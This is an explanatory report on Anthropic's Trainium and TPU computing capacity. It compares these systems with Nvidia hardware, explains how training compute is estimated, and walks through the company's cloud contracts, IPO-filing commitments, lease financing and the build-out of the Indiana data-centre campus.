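# Anthropic's Trainium and TPU clusters: how they compare with Nvidia systems and what training compute they provide

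## Chips, clusters and how training compute is counted

Anthropic runs its Claude AI models on several makes of chip. Much of its computing comes from Amazon's Trainium chips, many of them in a cluster called Project Rainier, and from Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), of which Google agreed in 2025 to provide up to one million. Anthropic also rents chips made by Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips and the main supplier to most of Anthropic's competitors. A few units and one formula are needed to compare these systems and estimate how large a model Anthropic could train on them.

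Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs are all accelerators, built for the arithmetic of AI models. That arithmetic is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers (matrices), and most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another's results. A conventional processor, or CPU, runs a few streams of varied instructions very fast, while an accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units working at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a forecast of AI progress, explains that this makes accelerators far more effective for work that can be split up in this way. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the arithmetic units store the model's numbers and supply them to the units. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so data-centre operators connect accelerators into groups, and the groups into clusters of many thousands of chips that can work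 on a single job.

Amazon and Google design their own accelerators mainly to save money. *Methodology*, which the research group Epoch AI published for its chip-sales database, puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75 per cent, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $4,000. Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU and pays the chip company Broadcom to produce the physical design and order the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's margin on TPUs at around 60 per cent, which lowers the price of the same $1,000 chip to $2,500. Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, so that even less of the profit goes to outside firms. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also emphasised cost when Anthropic announced an expansion of its Trainium deal, promising customers "high performance at significantly lower cost". Jassy was promoting his own company's chips,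 however, and a low production cost does not guarantee a low rental price.

The standard comparison for AI chips is still Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that began shipping in late 2022. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, treats it as the baseline because no other AI chip has such deep software support and because so many clouds offer it. Nvidia's later generations are much faster, so a Trainium or TPU that beats an H100 may still be slower than what Nvidia currently sells.

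### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into producing a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the standard way to estimate the total from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

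A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6). For comparison, the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity that a run turns into useful work on the model. It falls well short of 100 per cent because arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its model database, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs. Over that range, the invented run comes to between 2.6 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Utilisation also depends on how the software and servers are configured. Nvidia reports that, for this reason, its partners' clusters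 routinely deliver 8 to 12 per cent less throughput than its own reference systems, which use the same Nvidia hardware.

Training compute can also be estimated from the model. For each token of text (a word or part of a word), a model does roughly two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters used for each token if the model doesn't use all of them. The hypothetical run would be enough to train a trillion-parameter model on some 58 trillion tokens. Epoch AI prefers this method when a developer has published the parameter and token counts, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Anthropic doesn't publish them for Claude, so Claude's training compute has to be estimated from the hardware.

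### One chip, several peak speeds

The second term in the formula causes the most trouble in practice because its value depends on precision, the number of bits that the chip uses for each number. BF16 is a common 16-bit format and FP8 is an 8-bit one. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. For example, SemiAnalysis lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Using fewer bits also makes rounding coarser, and developers have to prevent this from spoiling the training. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database assumes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, though only "to the best of our knowledge".

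Nvidia's data sheets usually give a higher figure still, 3,958 trillion for the H100 in FP8. The chip can reach that figure only on sparse matrices, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, according to Nvidia documentation quoted by the GPU vendor Spheron. The hardware skips the zeros and in theory finishes in half the time. Epoch AI believes that large training runs do not use this feature, so it halves the advertised figure to get the dense one. The H100's peak may therefore be listed as 989, 1,979 or 3,958 trillion. Comparing Nvidia's sparse figure with a TPU's dense figure understates the TPU's relative performance by half.

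Even chip counts can be misleading, because sources differ in what they count as a GPU. Most of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs go into GB200 and GB300 systems, which have two GPUs for every CPU, and each of those GPUs contains two pieces of silicon. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Blackwell shipments at six million GPUs, he was counting the pieces of silicon. Epoch AI interprets his figure as three million GPUs in the ordinary sense.

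Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents so that they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, then multiplies by the number of chips. If the hypothetical cluster's 10^15 FLOP/s per chip is an 8-bit figure, its 100,000 chips amount to about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs amount to 2.3 million. Using 8-bit rates makes little difference for most chips, but it raises the count for any chip whose 8-bit rate is more than double its 16-bit rate.

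Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy. It leaves out memory and networking, where these systems differ far more than they do in arithmetic. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), compared the total high-bandwidth memory in one tightly linked group of chips, which ranged from under 1 terabyte in an older eight-chip Nvidia server to 49 terabytes in a 256-chip group of Google's TPUs. A model too big for one group has to send part of its traffic over slower links. The unit is also based on data-sheet specifications. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing a chip from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in selling GPUs, that should have comfortably beaten the H100 on paper, and found that its specifications were a poor guide to its real performance. Software has changed since 2024, but the same caution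 applies to any accelerator that developers know less well than Nvidia's.

### Gigawatts

Companies often describe a cluster by its electric power instead of its number of chips. Its computing capacity depends on the critical IT load, which is the power available to the computers themselves. The whole site needs more power than this, for cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment.

Epoch AI has calculated how power is used in a data centre full of Nvidia GB200 systems at peak load. For every watt the GPUs draw, the servers draw 1.53 watts in total, including the GPUs. Switches and other shared computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and other overheads multiply it by a further 1.4, bringing the site's total to 2.44 watts. A 1,000-megawatt site therefore has about 714 megawatts for computing equipment (the critical IT load), of which the GPUs use only 410. For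 Amazon and Google, Epoch AI usually assumes a multiplier of 1.2 for cooling and other overheads, which would leave 833 megawatts for computing equipment in a site of the same size.

A "gigawatt" in a press release could refer to IT power or to the power of the whole site. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI meant IT power, and estimates that the true IT load would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 if it meant the whole site. Both readings refer to capacity. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so treating a cluster's average consumption as its capacity would underestimate its size.

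The amount of compute a gigawatt can support depends on the chips. According to Epoch AI, an H100 accounts for 1,453 watts of IT load, including its share of the server and network, while a GPU in a GB200 system accounts for 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much computation. A gigawatt of IT load therefore supports about 690,000 H100-equivalents with H100s and 1.2 million with GB200s. In Epoch AI's data, the main Project Rainier campus has about a quarter more IT power than OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, but about a fifth fewer H100-equivalents, because Trainium2 does less computation per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

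### Four uses for the same chips

A company never has its whole fleet available for one training run. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of making a model, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and its parameters are adjusted after each batch. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model makes many attempts at tasks such as programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Both stages count towards training compute, but they place different demands on hardware because generating attempts in reinforcement learning is the same kind of work as answering customers.

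Researchers also need chips to test ideas in small runs, to check in larger runs that a design works before the company commits a cluster to it for months, and to generate artificial training data. These uses can take a large share of a company's research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The estimate covers one company in one year, before reinforcement learning became as important as it is now, and the proportion at Anthropic may be quite different.

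The fourth use is serving, also called inference, which means running finished models for customers. It brings in the revenue that pays for the other uses. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on it in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Customer demand varies over the day, and Anthropic schedules training around the peak hours to reduce costs, according to an unnamed source quoted in *AI's compute wars* (2026), from the news site Axios. Anthropic has also spent years on software that assigns jobs to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an article about the company's stock-market prospectus.

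If the owner of the hypothetical cluster uses half of its chips to serve customers and a quarter for experiments, 25,000 chips remain for the 100-day run, and the run's total compute drops from 3.5 × 10^26 to 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. When the only public number is the size of the fleet, it is easy to overestimate training compute by this factor of four.

### Kinds of evidence

Contracts are the firmest evidence of intent, especially when they appear in a filing such as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), because a company faces legal liability for false statements in a prospectus. They mostly fix sums of money. Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver, as Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, so a signed commitment may be years away from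 a working chip. Satellite images and building permits give a better idea of what exists. Epoch AI reckons that 80 per cent of its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, though Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment to count, and photographs cannot show whose jobs are running inside. Specifications state peak performance precisely, but real workloads do not reach it. Measurements on real workloads are the best guide to performance, but there are few for Trainium and TPUs, and each holds only for the model and software tested. Published prices are a loose guide to what a customer of Anthropic's size pays, because large buyers negotiate their own terms. Outside estimates combine all of these sources and can be badly off even when done carefully. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, and a month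 later Amazon disclosed that it was 1.4 million.

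## What Amazon, Google and Anthropic have agreed

Anthropic signed most of its current agreements for Trainium chips and TPUs between October 2025 and April 2026, and the companies announced them in gigawatts and numbers of chips. Anthropic's IPO filing, published in October 2026, described the agreements in dollars, with dates and exit terms. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, mainly because a gigawatt figure is usually the most a supplier might provide, while a dollar figure is often the least Anthropic must pay.

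### Amazon

Amazon announced Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, in December 2024, and said in October 2025 that it was in use. That month Anthropic described the cluster as hundreds of thousands of chips in several US data centres. Anthropic also called Amazon its primary training partner and cloud provider in the announcement of a large deal with Google.

In April 2026 Amazon and Anthropic signed a much bigger agreement. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, in return for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. The deal covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option on later generations. It also covers Graviton, Amazon's conventional processor, so some of the spending will not go to AI accelerators. Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of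 2026. It gave no dates for the remaining capacity, about four-fifths of the 5 gigawatts.

Anthropic needed the first gigawatt quickly. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, and the company acknowledged that growth in consumer use had made Claude less reliable at peak hours. Amazon is Anthropic's main training partner, but their deal is partly for inference. Some of the new capacity was for serving customers in Asia and Europe, and some was for Bedrock, the Amazon service through which cloud customers use Claude.

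### Google and Broadcom

Under the October 2025 deal with Google, Anthropic planned to use up to one million TPUs. It valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. The announcement did not specify which generation of TPU Anthropic would use. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, mentioned the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, but only as part of Google's range. A million TPUs amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents only if all of them are Ironwood chips.

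On 6 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called it the company's most significant compute commitment so far. The vast majority of the machines will be in the United States.

Broadcom told investors in a filing that the new capacity would be 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the gigawatt due in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Broadcom also agreed to supply networking and other parts for Google's next AI racks through 2031. It added a condition that Anthropic had left out of its announcement, which is that Anthropic's use of the extra capacity depends on its continued commercial performance.

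### Minimums, ceilings, cancellable contracts and estimates

Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) on 18 November 2026. It had published the registration statement on 26 October and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November, changing some of the compute figures.

The firmest sums in the 2 November amendment are minimum spending commitments. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google from April 2026 to July 2033 and at least $110.0 billion with Amazon from May 2026 to April 2036, according to Sean. It also has a smaller minimum commitment for Microsoft's cloud. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) explains that Anthropic can leave early only if the supplier materially breaches the contract and does not fix the breach.

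The Google figure was about $114.5 billion in the filing's first public version, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and later grew by $6.8 billion. Google and Anthropic signed the underlying agreement in March 2026 and were still amending it in October, which probably explains the increase. An earlier press report put Anthropic's Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements, so the filing neither confirms nor refutes it.

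Spread evenly over each contract, Anthropic's minimum commitments come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon. Amazon may be the primary training partner, but Anthropic has committed to spend 50% more per year with Google. Actual spending could differ because Anthropic can exceed either minimum.

Upper limits are much weaker evidence. "Up to 5 gigawatts" and "up to one million TPUs" are compatible with any smaller amount, and the $110 billion minimum is a sum of money that may or may not buy 5 gigawatts of chips.

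Some of the largest contracts are also easy to cancel. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, mostly over the next three years, for Nvidia-based capacity. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. The $120.5 billion is therefore not directly comparable with Amazon's $110.0 billion, which is a minimum that Anthropic can hardly avoid paying.

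Anthropic has also agreed to take more TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031, which it estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. The cost depends on how much capacity the providers deliver, how they deploy it and the price. Anthropic does not include this estimate in its table of contractual obligations.

| Agreement | Sum | Kind of figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
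| Google, cloud capacity | $121.3 billion | Minimum | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon, cloud capacity | $110.0 billion | Minimum | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| TPU equipment lease | $125.2 billion | Lease payments, before interest | Five years |
| Later TPU capacity | $125–150 billion | Estimate, outside the obligations table | Delivery 2028 to 2031 |
| SpaceXAI, Nvidia capacity | Up to $120.5 billion | Ceiling, cancellable from early 2027 | Into 2029 |

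The $125.2 billion equipment lease is part of Anthropic Direct, described below. Anthropic reports this signed obligation separately from the $125–150 billion estimate, which is a forecast for later capacity.

### Why the published totals differ

Between September and November 2026, press figures for Anthropic's total commitments ranged from $517 billion to $900.9 billion. Anthropic signed additional commitments during those months, but most of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

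The lowest number comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published in September. The figure is the publication's own tally of recent deals with SpaceX, Google and others, and it predates the public filing.

Forlini, writing on the day the filing appeared, calculated a total of $542–567 billion by adding the $125–150 billion TPU estimate to $417 billion of other commitments. She attributes the $417 billion to a deal with "various providers" on 31 December 2025. That cannot be right, because Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found only $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments at that date, and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun. Anthropic signed the large Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI contracts in the following months. The $417 billion is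 more likely the sum of many agreements, most of them from 2026, and Forlini seems to have mistaken a balance-sheet date for a signing date.

A total of about $800 billion also circulated. It probably comes from adding three figures in the October filing, which sum to $832 billion: $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at 30 June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun by then, and about $245 billion of obligations that Anthropic took on later. Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap, so the sum may count some money twice. In October, Anthropic had left its own total blank.

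Anthropic filled in the blank in November, first with $895.4 billion and then, in the amendment of 10 November, with $900.9 billion. These are the only totals that Anthropic calculated itself, and they cover purchase and lease obligations of every kind, including buildings and power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest comes between 2031 and 2045.

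| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information, September | Deals from eleven months, before the filing was public |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of commitments plus the TPU estimate for 2028–2031 |
| About $800 billion | Press, after the October filing | Probably purchase commitments, leases not begun and later additions, with some overlap |
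| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire, 14 November | Its own ledger of signed contracts at face value, ceilings included |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | All purchase and lease obligations, without the TPU estimate |

Adding the TPU estimate to the last figure would give between $1.03 and $1.05 trillion. But not all of the $900.9 billion is firm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was subject to contractual conditions or termination rights, which would leave about $682 billion without them. AIStockWire's ledger marks only $441.7 billion as non-cancellable, but it covers fewer contracts.

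The individual minimums are a better guide than the grand totals to how much Trainium and TPU capacity Anthropic will get. The totals are of little use for this because they combine chips with buildings, gas and electricity, and Nvidia systems with everything else.

### Anthropic Direct

When Anthropic rents from a cloud company, the cloud company buys the chips, builds or leases the data centre, finds the power and runs the machines. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips from one party and a place to run them from another, under separate contracts. Its partners still find the land and power and operate the buildings, so Anthropic owns very little of this infrastructure. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

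The arrangement lets Anthropic secure data-centre space early and put off the larger spending on accelerators, which it told investors is its strategy. Space and power take longest to arrange, and a building leased now can house whichever make of chip is the best value when construction ends. Anthropic reports that its first Direct facility began operating in 2026, names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operating services, and expects Direct to make up a growing share of its compute investment. A financing agreement for the chip lease took effect on 31 March, so Forlini's date of around 30 September 2026 for the first contracts is too late.

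In exchange for more control, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would otherwise carry. Some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, with prices that rise annually. Anthropic has to pay for contracted compute even if it doesn't use it, and at sites with their own gas-fired generators it also pays for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre operator's power purchases. The chip leases last five years. Global Data Center Hub points out that the power contracts will outlast several generations of hardware, so Anthropic is counting on still wanting that much electricity at those sites for chips that have not yet been designed.

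### How the TPU lease is financed

Chips for a gigawatt of capacity cost tens of billions of dollars, and whoever leases them to Anthropic has to buy them first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors financed the first batch, somewhat more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems.

1. Anthropic commits to leasing the systems for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this transaction, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the group, with Blackstone and several global banks.
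3. AI XPV Platform uses the loans to buy the racks, and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

The debt comes in three layers, or tranches. The $6 billion A1 tranche pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, and the $24 billion A2 tranche pays 5.75 per cent. The $4.5 billion B tranche pays 8.5 per cent because its lenders are repaid only after the A1 and A2 lenders and have no outside support.

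Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, provides the support for A1 and A2. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The lenders receive the proceeds, and Broadcom pays whatever the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $15 billion, ignoring interest. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything.

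Broadcom's promise lowers Anthropic's costs without requiring Broadcom to lend anything upfront. The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper bound on the value of the promise, because A2 lenders are also repaid first and would accept a lower rate even without the promise.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. At five US sites, developers have set up project companies that borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of critical IT load. Fluidstack rents the buildings, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google also received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The Lake Mariner debt carries 7.75 per cent interest even with Google's support, possibly because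 lenders worry about construction delays.

Separately from its promise to the lenders, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (formal IOUs) from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms, which appear in contracts attached to the filing. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under an equipment lease, and the notes can cover only those fees, so Anthropic never receives cash from them. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so at 9 per cent, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.19 billion in two years.

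That makes the notes an expensive way to pay rent, at slightly more than the 8.5 per cent on the unsupported tranche, although they may also convert into Anthropic shares. They seem meant more for a cash shortage than for ordinary use. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, says Anthropic expected to issue none before its IPO. After certain defaults, however, much of the lease could fall due at once, and Anthropic might be unable to use the notes to pay it.

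The $42 billion would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease. The $34.5 billion loan is also much smaller than the lease, so it can have paid for only part of the equipment. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the loan as the first in a series intended to support more than 20 gigawatts for AI companies, including OpenAI, through 2028.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders, lenders and competitors

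Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic, own part of the company, lend it money, use its models, and develop AI models that compete with Claude. They also bring it customers. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Amazon had invested $8 billion before the April 2026 pact. It then invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. By the October filing, $15 billion was still available, in $5 billion installments that Anthropic unlocks as it reaches compute capacity milestones. Amazon's quarterly report lists $18 billion invested, so it had presumably already paid the first installment. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, through December 2030. That offer shrinks by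 as much as $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the IPO.

Some of the money goes in a circle, with a supplier investing in Anthropic and Anthropic spending the investment on the supplier's chips. This is a worry because both can report growth that no outside customer has paid for, but it accounts for a minority of the sums. If Anthropic drew all $33 billion that Amazon has invested or offered and spent it with Amazon, it would cover 30 per cent of the $110 billion minimum. Google's $30 billion under the March agreement would cover about a quarter of the minimum for Google. The rest has to come from customers and other investors.

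Dependence on suppliers is a more serious problem. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could learn things about its business that would help them compete with it. It also disclosed potential conflicts of interest with Broadcom, which sets prices for hardware that Anthropic can get from few other suppliers. This influence doesn't come mainly from formal control, since Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares and their ownership is capped at 12 and 14.99 per cent respectively. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Adding it Up* that because the rules on related parties depend on voting shares, Anthropic's largest business relationships don't appear in the parts of the prospectus that list related parties.

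Amazon also has a strong financial reason to keep supplying Anthropic with chips. It valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over a decade. Damaging Anthropic would reduce the value of those holdings by more than Amazon could easily gain from weakening a competitor. No comparable public figure exists for Google, which doesn't disclose the size of its stake in its accounts.

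Epoch AI's case study gives the best argument for these ties. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Lenders have since committed nearly that much, much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. They had little evidence that so young a company could keep up payments for years, whereas Broadcom and Google had long records of paying their debts. Epoch AI also stresses that investors lent $4.5 billion for the TPUs without Broadcom's backing, but this was only 13 per cent of the loan and carried a much higher interest rate. It seems unlikely that Anthropic could have raised the other $30 billion so early on its own credit at a similar interest rate.

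Much of the suppliers' backing depends on Anthropic doing well. Google can defer its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, Amazon provides its money only as capacity becomes available, and Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts depend on Anthropic's commercial performance. If demand for Claude slumped, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments but would have less help meeting them.

Anthropic is less exposed to this than it was. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17.0 billion and its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the IPO. But the $70.7 billion due in the following year was slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected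 growth, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. Outsiders can't check what growth that scenario assumes.

### From contracts to working chips

The published contracts do not show how many chips Anthropic is buying. According to Rijo, the companies blacked out large parts of them, including the price of each pod (a linked group of TPUs) and the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's payments. Without the price per pod, $121.3 billion could mean many older chips or fewer new ones. It could also cover storage and ordinary processors, which Amazon's deal explicitly includes.

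The delivery dates in the announcements are expectations, and suppliers sometimes deliver late. Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned. Microsoft's contract with Anthropic allows Anthropic to cancel any block of capacity that has not been delivered. The minimums for Amazon and Google run into the 2030s, so a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the compute Anthropic has for training in 2027 without changing the total it pays.

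The agreements also don't reserve a share of the chips for training. Anthropic tells investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had.

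## What has been built

By late 2026 Amazon had probably finished more than half of a 32-building campus for Anthropic's Trainium chips in Indiana. The TPU sites that Anthropic leases through Fluidstack were much further behind, with one small building in use and part of a second switched on. Outsiders can follow both projects through satellite images, permits and companies' remarks to investors, but they know far less about the TPUs that Anthropic rents inside Google's own data centres.

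### The New Carlisle campus

Project Rainier's main campus occupies 1,200 acres of former farmland near New Carlisle. In October 2025 Amazon announced that the project was fully operational, but only seven of the 30 planned buildings were running, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025).

Work began in February 2024, when contractors started clearing land, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the site's entry in a public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI now expects 32 buildings and estimates that 18 were operating by 19 October 2026, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. It ranks the campus just behind OpenAI's in Abilene and just ahead of Meta's Prometheus among the 99 sites in the database.

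| Buildings | Operating from | IT power of whole campus | H100-equivalents on campus | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | June 2025 | 398 MW | 300,000 | Roofs complete for over five months |
| 8–11 | December 2025 | 626 MW | 471,000 | Generators and roof chimneys look complete |
| 12–16 | March 2026 | 910 MW | 686,000 | Pace of earlier buildings |
| 17–18 | October 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Rule of thumb |
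| 19–32 | March 2028 (forecast) | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 | Pace of earlier buildings |

DataCenterNews puts the finished campus's total power at 2.2 gigawatts, while Amazon's permit for the last 14 buildings suggests 2.3 gigawatts. Dividing the higher figure by 1.2, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads at Amazon, leaves about 1.9 gigawatts for the computers.

### How Epoch AI makes the estimate

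Most of the dates come from satellite images, in which analysts look for finished roofs and backup generators. As a rule of thumb, they assume that a building at New Carlisle starts operating about five months after its roof is complete.

Analysts usually estimate power by counting cooling equipment, because a building can't run more computers than it can cool. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In other cases where Epoch AI had a reference value, the method gave between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But the estimate can be very inaccurate if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

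Epoch AI uses air-quality permits to estimate capacity for most of New Carlisle, because Amazon relies mainly on outside air there and counting coolers doesn't work. Amazon needs the permits for its diesel backup generators, and they list the generators' number and size. Operators often install enough backup power to cover peak demand, but some install much less, so a permit can understate a site's capacity. Plans can also change after a company files for a permit.

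Dividing the IT power by the power needed per chip then gives the number of chips that would fit. Epoch AI could check this estimate for the first seven buildings because the head of AWS said in an October 2025 interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. That works out to roughly 800 watts per chip, which is plausible.

The evidence for Buildings 17 and 18 is much weaker. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image, from 3 June 2026, shows finished roofs but incomplete generators and cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated October by adding four months to its usual five, but has no later image to confirm the date. The more reliable figures for the campus therefore cover only the first 16 buildings: 910 megawatts and 686,000 H100-equivalents.

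In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 gigawatt of total site power in January 2026. Its database's current figures show that this happened in March. Epoch AI's forecast of March 2028 for the last 14 buildings is less certain. It assumes that they were at the foundation stage in May 2026 and will take another 22 months from there, as the first 16 did. But Epoch AI's note on the June image describes the land as still bare, with no building foundations visible, so the assumed starting point may be too early.

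### How many Trainium2 chips Anthropic uses

Published counts of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips range from 400,000 to more than a million. The lowest was a forecast for Project Rainier that SemiAnalysis made in December 2024, before any of the buildings had opened.

In October 2025 Amazon reported nearly 500,000 chips in Project Rainier, which it described as spread across several US data centres. But the head of AWS said about 500,000 were in Indiana alone, and the power of the first seven buildings there fits that number. Nearly all of the project's chips therefore seem to have been on the Indiana campus at that time.

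Amazon's figure of more than one million covers all the Trainium2 chips used to train or serve Claude, at every site, so it doesn't mean that Project Rainier itself doubled in size. Amazon first gave the figure as a forecast for the end of 2025 and now states it as fact.

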